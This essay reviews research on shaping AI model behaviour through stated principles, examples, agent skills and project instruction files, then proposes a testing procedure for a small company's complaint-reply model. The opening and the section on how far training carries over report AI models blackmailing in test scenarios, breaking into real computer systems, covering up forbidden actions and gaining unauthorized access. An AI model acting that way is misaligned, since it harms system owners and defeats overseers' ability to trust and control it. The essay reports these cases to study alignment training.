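Blackmail still occurred in 19 percent of cases. Trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had learned to describe the character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best.

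### How far the training carries over

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic. It states that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

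By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

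Lindsey's statement is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over further than other training, but they tested this on only a few fictional dilemmas and one kind of audit, mostly with smaller and older models. They warned that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. An agent absorbed in breaking into a computer faces a different temptation from one that has found an engineer's secret in an email. Explaining reasons is therefore more likely to work than adding more similar examples, but an organization still has to check what its model does in situations it cares about.

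The clothing company also has only a handful of replies and a prompt, while Anthropic has millions of tokens and a training program. Studies of agents that receive written guidance while they work are closer to the company's situation.

### Written procedures for agents

An agent skill is a folder that an agent can open when needed, with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills written by people help agents. It used 87 tasks, from hydrology to company filings, and 18 combinations of a language model and the software that connects it to tools. Each combination tried every task with and without the skills, and an automatic test checked whether it succeeded.

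The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. To compare systems that start from different levels, the researchers also calculated the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

(rate with skills − rate without) / (1 − rate without)

For the averages, this is (0.505 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.25, so the skills removed about a quarter of the failures. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned more about software and mathematics from their training, so a written procedure adds less.

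The average probably overstates the benefit for a typical task, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills also made prompts longer, and no comparison used irrelevant text of the same length. The collection of tasks has changed, so *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in papers that used earlier versions.

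More documentation did not mean more help.

| Length of the guidance | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 points |
| Standard | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 points |

Each task came with its own skills, so this table compares different tasks. Perhaps people wrote longer guides for harder tasks. Still, a gain of 0.7 points is a weak reason for a company to paste its entire staff handbook into a prompt.

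On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases the researchers examined, the skill prescribed a needlessly complex method, replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default, or led the agent to try a tool it couldn't get working. The skills typically described one correct method but not when to use a simpler one. Engineers had made the same omission when writing rules for expert systems. Li and colleagues propose that each skill state its limits and include a simpler fallback, but they did not test this.

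Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills before starting work. With these skills, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, while skills written by people raised the rates by 18 to 25 points. Some of the model-written skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and others went unused because the agent never found them. Writing skills also took effort away from the task. This suggests that having a model write the company's complaints policy without an expert's help is risky.

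Instruction files for software projects had much less effect. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be due to chance. Files written by models lowered it by 2 percent on the same tasks, which could also be chance, and by 0.5 percent on 300 tasks from other projects. The model-written files raised costs by more than 20 percent, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files made agents more efficient, but notes that the study did not control for how the agents received them.

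The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a program called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could look through the project themselves.

These agents worked from detailed task descriptions, which left less for a file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured only whether the finished code worked. A team may want its agents to use uv for other reasons, and the files did get agents to use it. The researchers recommend limiting such files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere. That would include a rule about storm apologies, which no model could discover from the complaint, but not an instruction to be polite.

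### A procedure for a small organization

The clothing company could combine these findings in five steps. Some evidence supports each step, but no trial has shown that the whole procedure works.

The company starts by collecting about 100 past complaints and looking for pairs that seem alike but need different replies, such as one about a parcel the warehouse forgot and one about a parcel delayed by a storm. It looks for these pairs because an example helps most when the model would have replied differently without it. This advice rests on a calculation and on experiments that mostly involved sorting and labeling. No one has tested whether a few contrasting pairs work better than the same number of ordinary cases for replies to customers.

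The model then drafts replies, and the head of customer service corrects them. R1's experts remembered missing conditions when they saw a bad diagram, and in *Teaching Claude Why* the rewriting step accounted for nearly all of the improvement from the advice examples. But in that paper Claude did the rewriting and had a written constitution to follow. An expert who corrects a dozen drafts by hand may get a smaller benefit, and may also grow used to the model's habits. The head of customer service should therefore answer a few complaints before seeing any drafts.

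For each correction, the head of customer service also gives a reason. The records might look like this.

| Complaint | Model's draft | Corrected reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse forgot a parcel for a week. | "We apologize for any inconvenience." | "We left your parcel in the warehouse for a week, and I'm sorry. It leaves today." | An apology should admit what we did. |
| Snow delayed a parcel. | "We're so sorry your parcel is late!" | "Snow closed the road on Monday. Your parcel should arrive on Thursday." | Customers distrust apologies for the weather. |
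| Snow delayed a suit for the funeral of the customer's father. | "Snow closed the road on Monday. Your suit should arrive on Thursday." | "I'm very sorry about your father. Snow has closed the road, so I'm looking for a shop near you that has the suit." | Sympathy is not an apology for the weather. |

The third draft copies the second reply and sounds heartless. A rule against saying "sorry" after a storm would have led to the same mistake, but the reason in the second row allows sympathy. Similarly, a doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule is meant to protect children's teeth can tell when to break it.

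The stated reason may be wrong, since MYCIN's physicians struggled to justify rules they followed every day. The company can check the reason by finding a new complaint for which it implies a particular reply, then asking the head of customer service to answer that complaint. If the two replies differ, the reason needs revising. The evidence that reasons help a model comes from fine-tuning on thousands of records, so the effect of adding a one-sentence reason to each of a few examples in a prompt is unknown.

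Firm limits belong in written rules. The company might require the model to report any injury to the safety team the same day and never to promise a refund above 200 dollars. Examples convey such limits poorly, because a few replies with small refunds don't show what the maximum is. The coding agents' use of uv suggests that models follow specific instructions well, but using a named tool is easier than recognizing an injury in a rambling message. The company should keep its list of rules short and state any exceptions. Since models don't follow every instruction every time, an ordinary program should also check the refund amount before a reply goes out.

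Before starting the other steps, the company sets aside 60 of its 100 complaints for the last step, testing, and doesn't use them to write examples, reasons or rules. Some of the 60 should be of kinds that the examples don't cover, because the Claude models trained on cases like the test did well on that test but didn't improve on the separate audit. If the company later turns a failed test case into an example, it needs a new test case to replace it.

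A test of 60 cases can reveal common problems but will often miss rare ones. A model that mishandles 5 percent of complaints has only about a 5 percent chance of handling 60 random ones correctly, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence of a lower failure rate. A model that mishandles 1 percent has about a 55 percent chance of a perfect score.

The company can answer some of the questions the research leaves open by running the same 60 complaints through the model with no guidance, with the examples alone, with the examples and rules, and with the examples, rules and reasons. The head of customer service would judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the reasons make no difference, the company can leave them out of the prompt and keep them in its records for whoever revises the examples next year.
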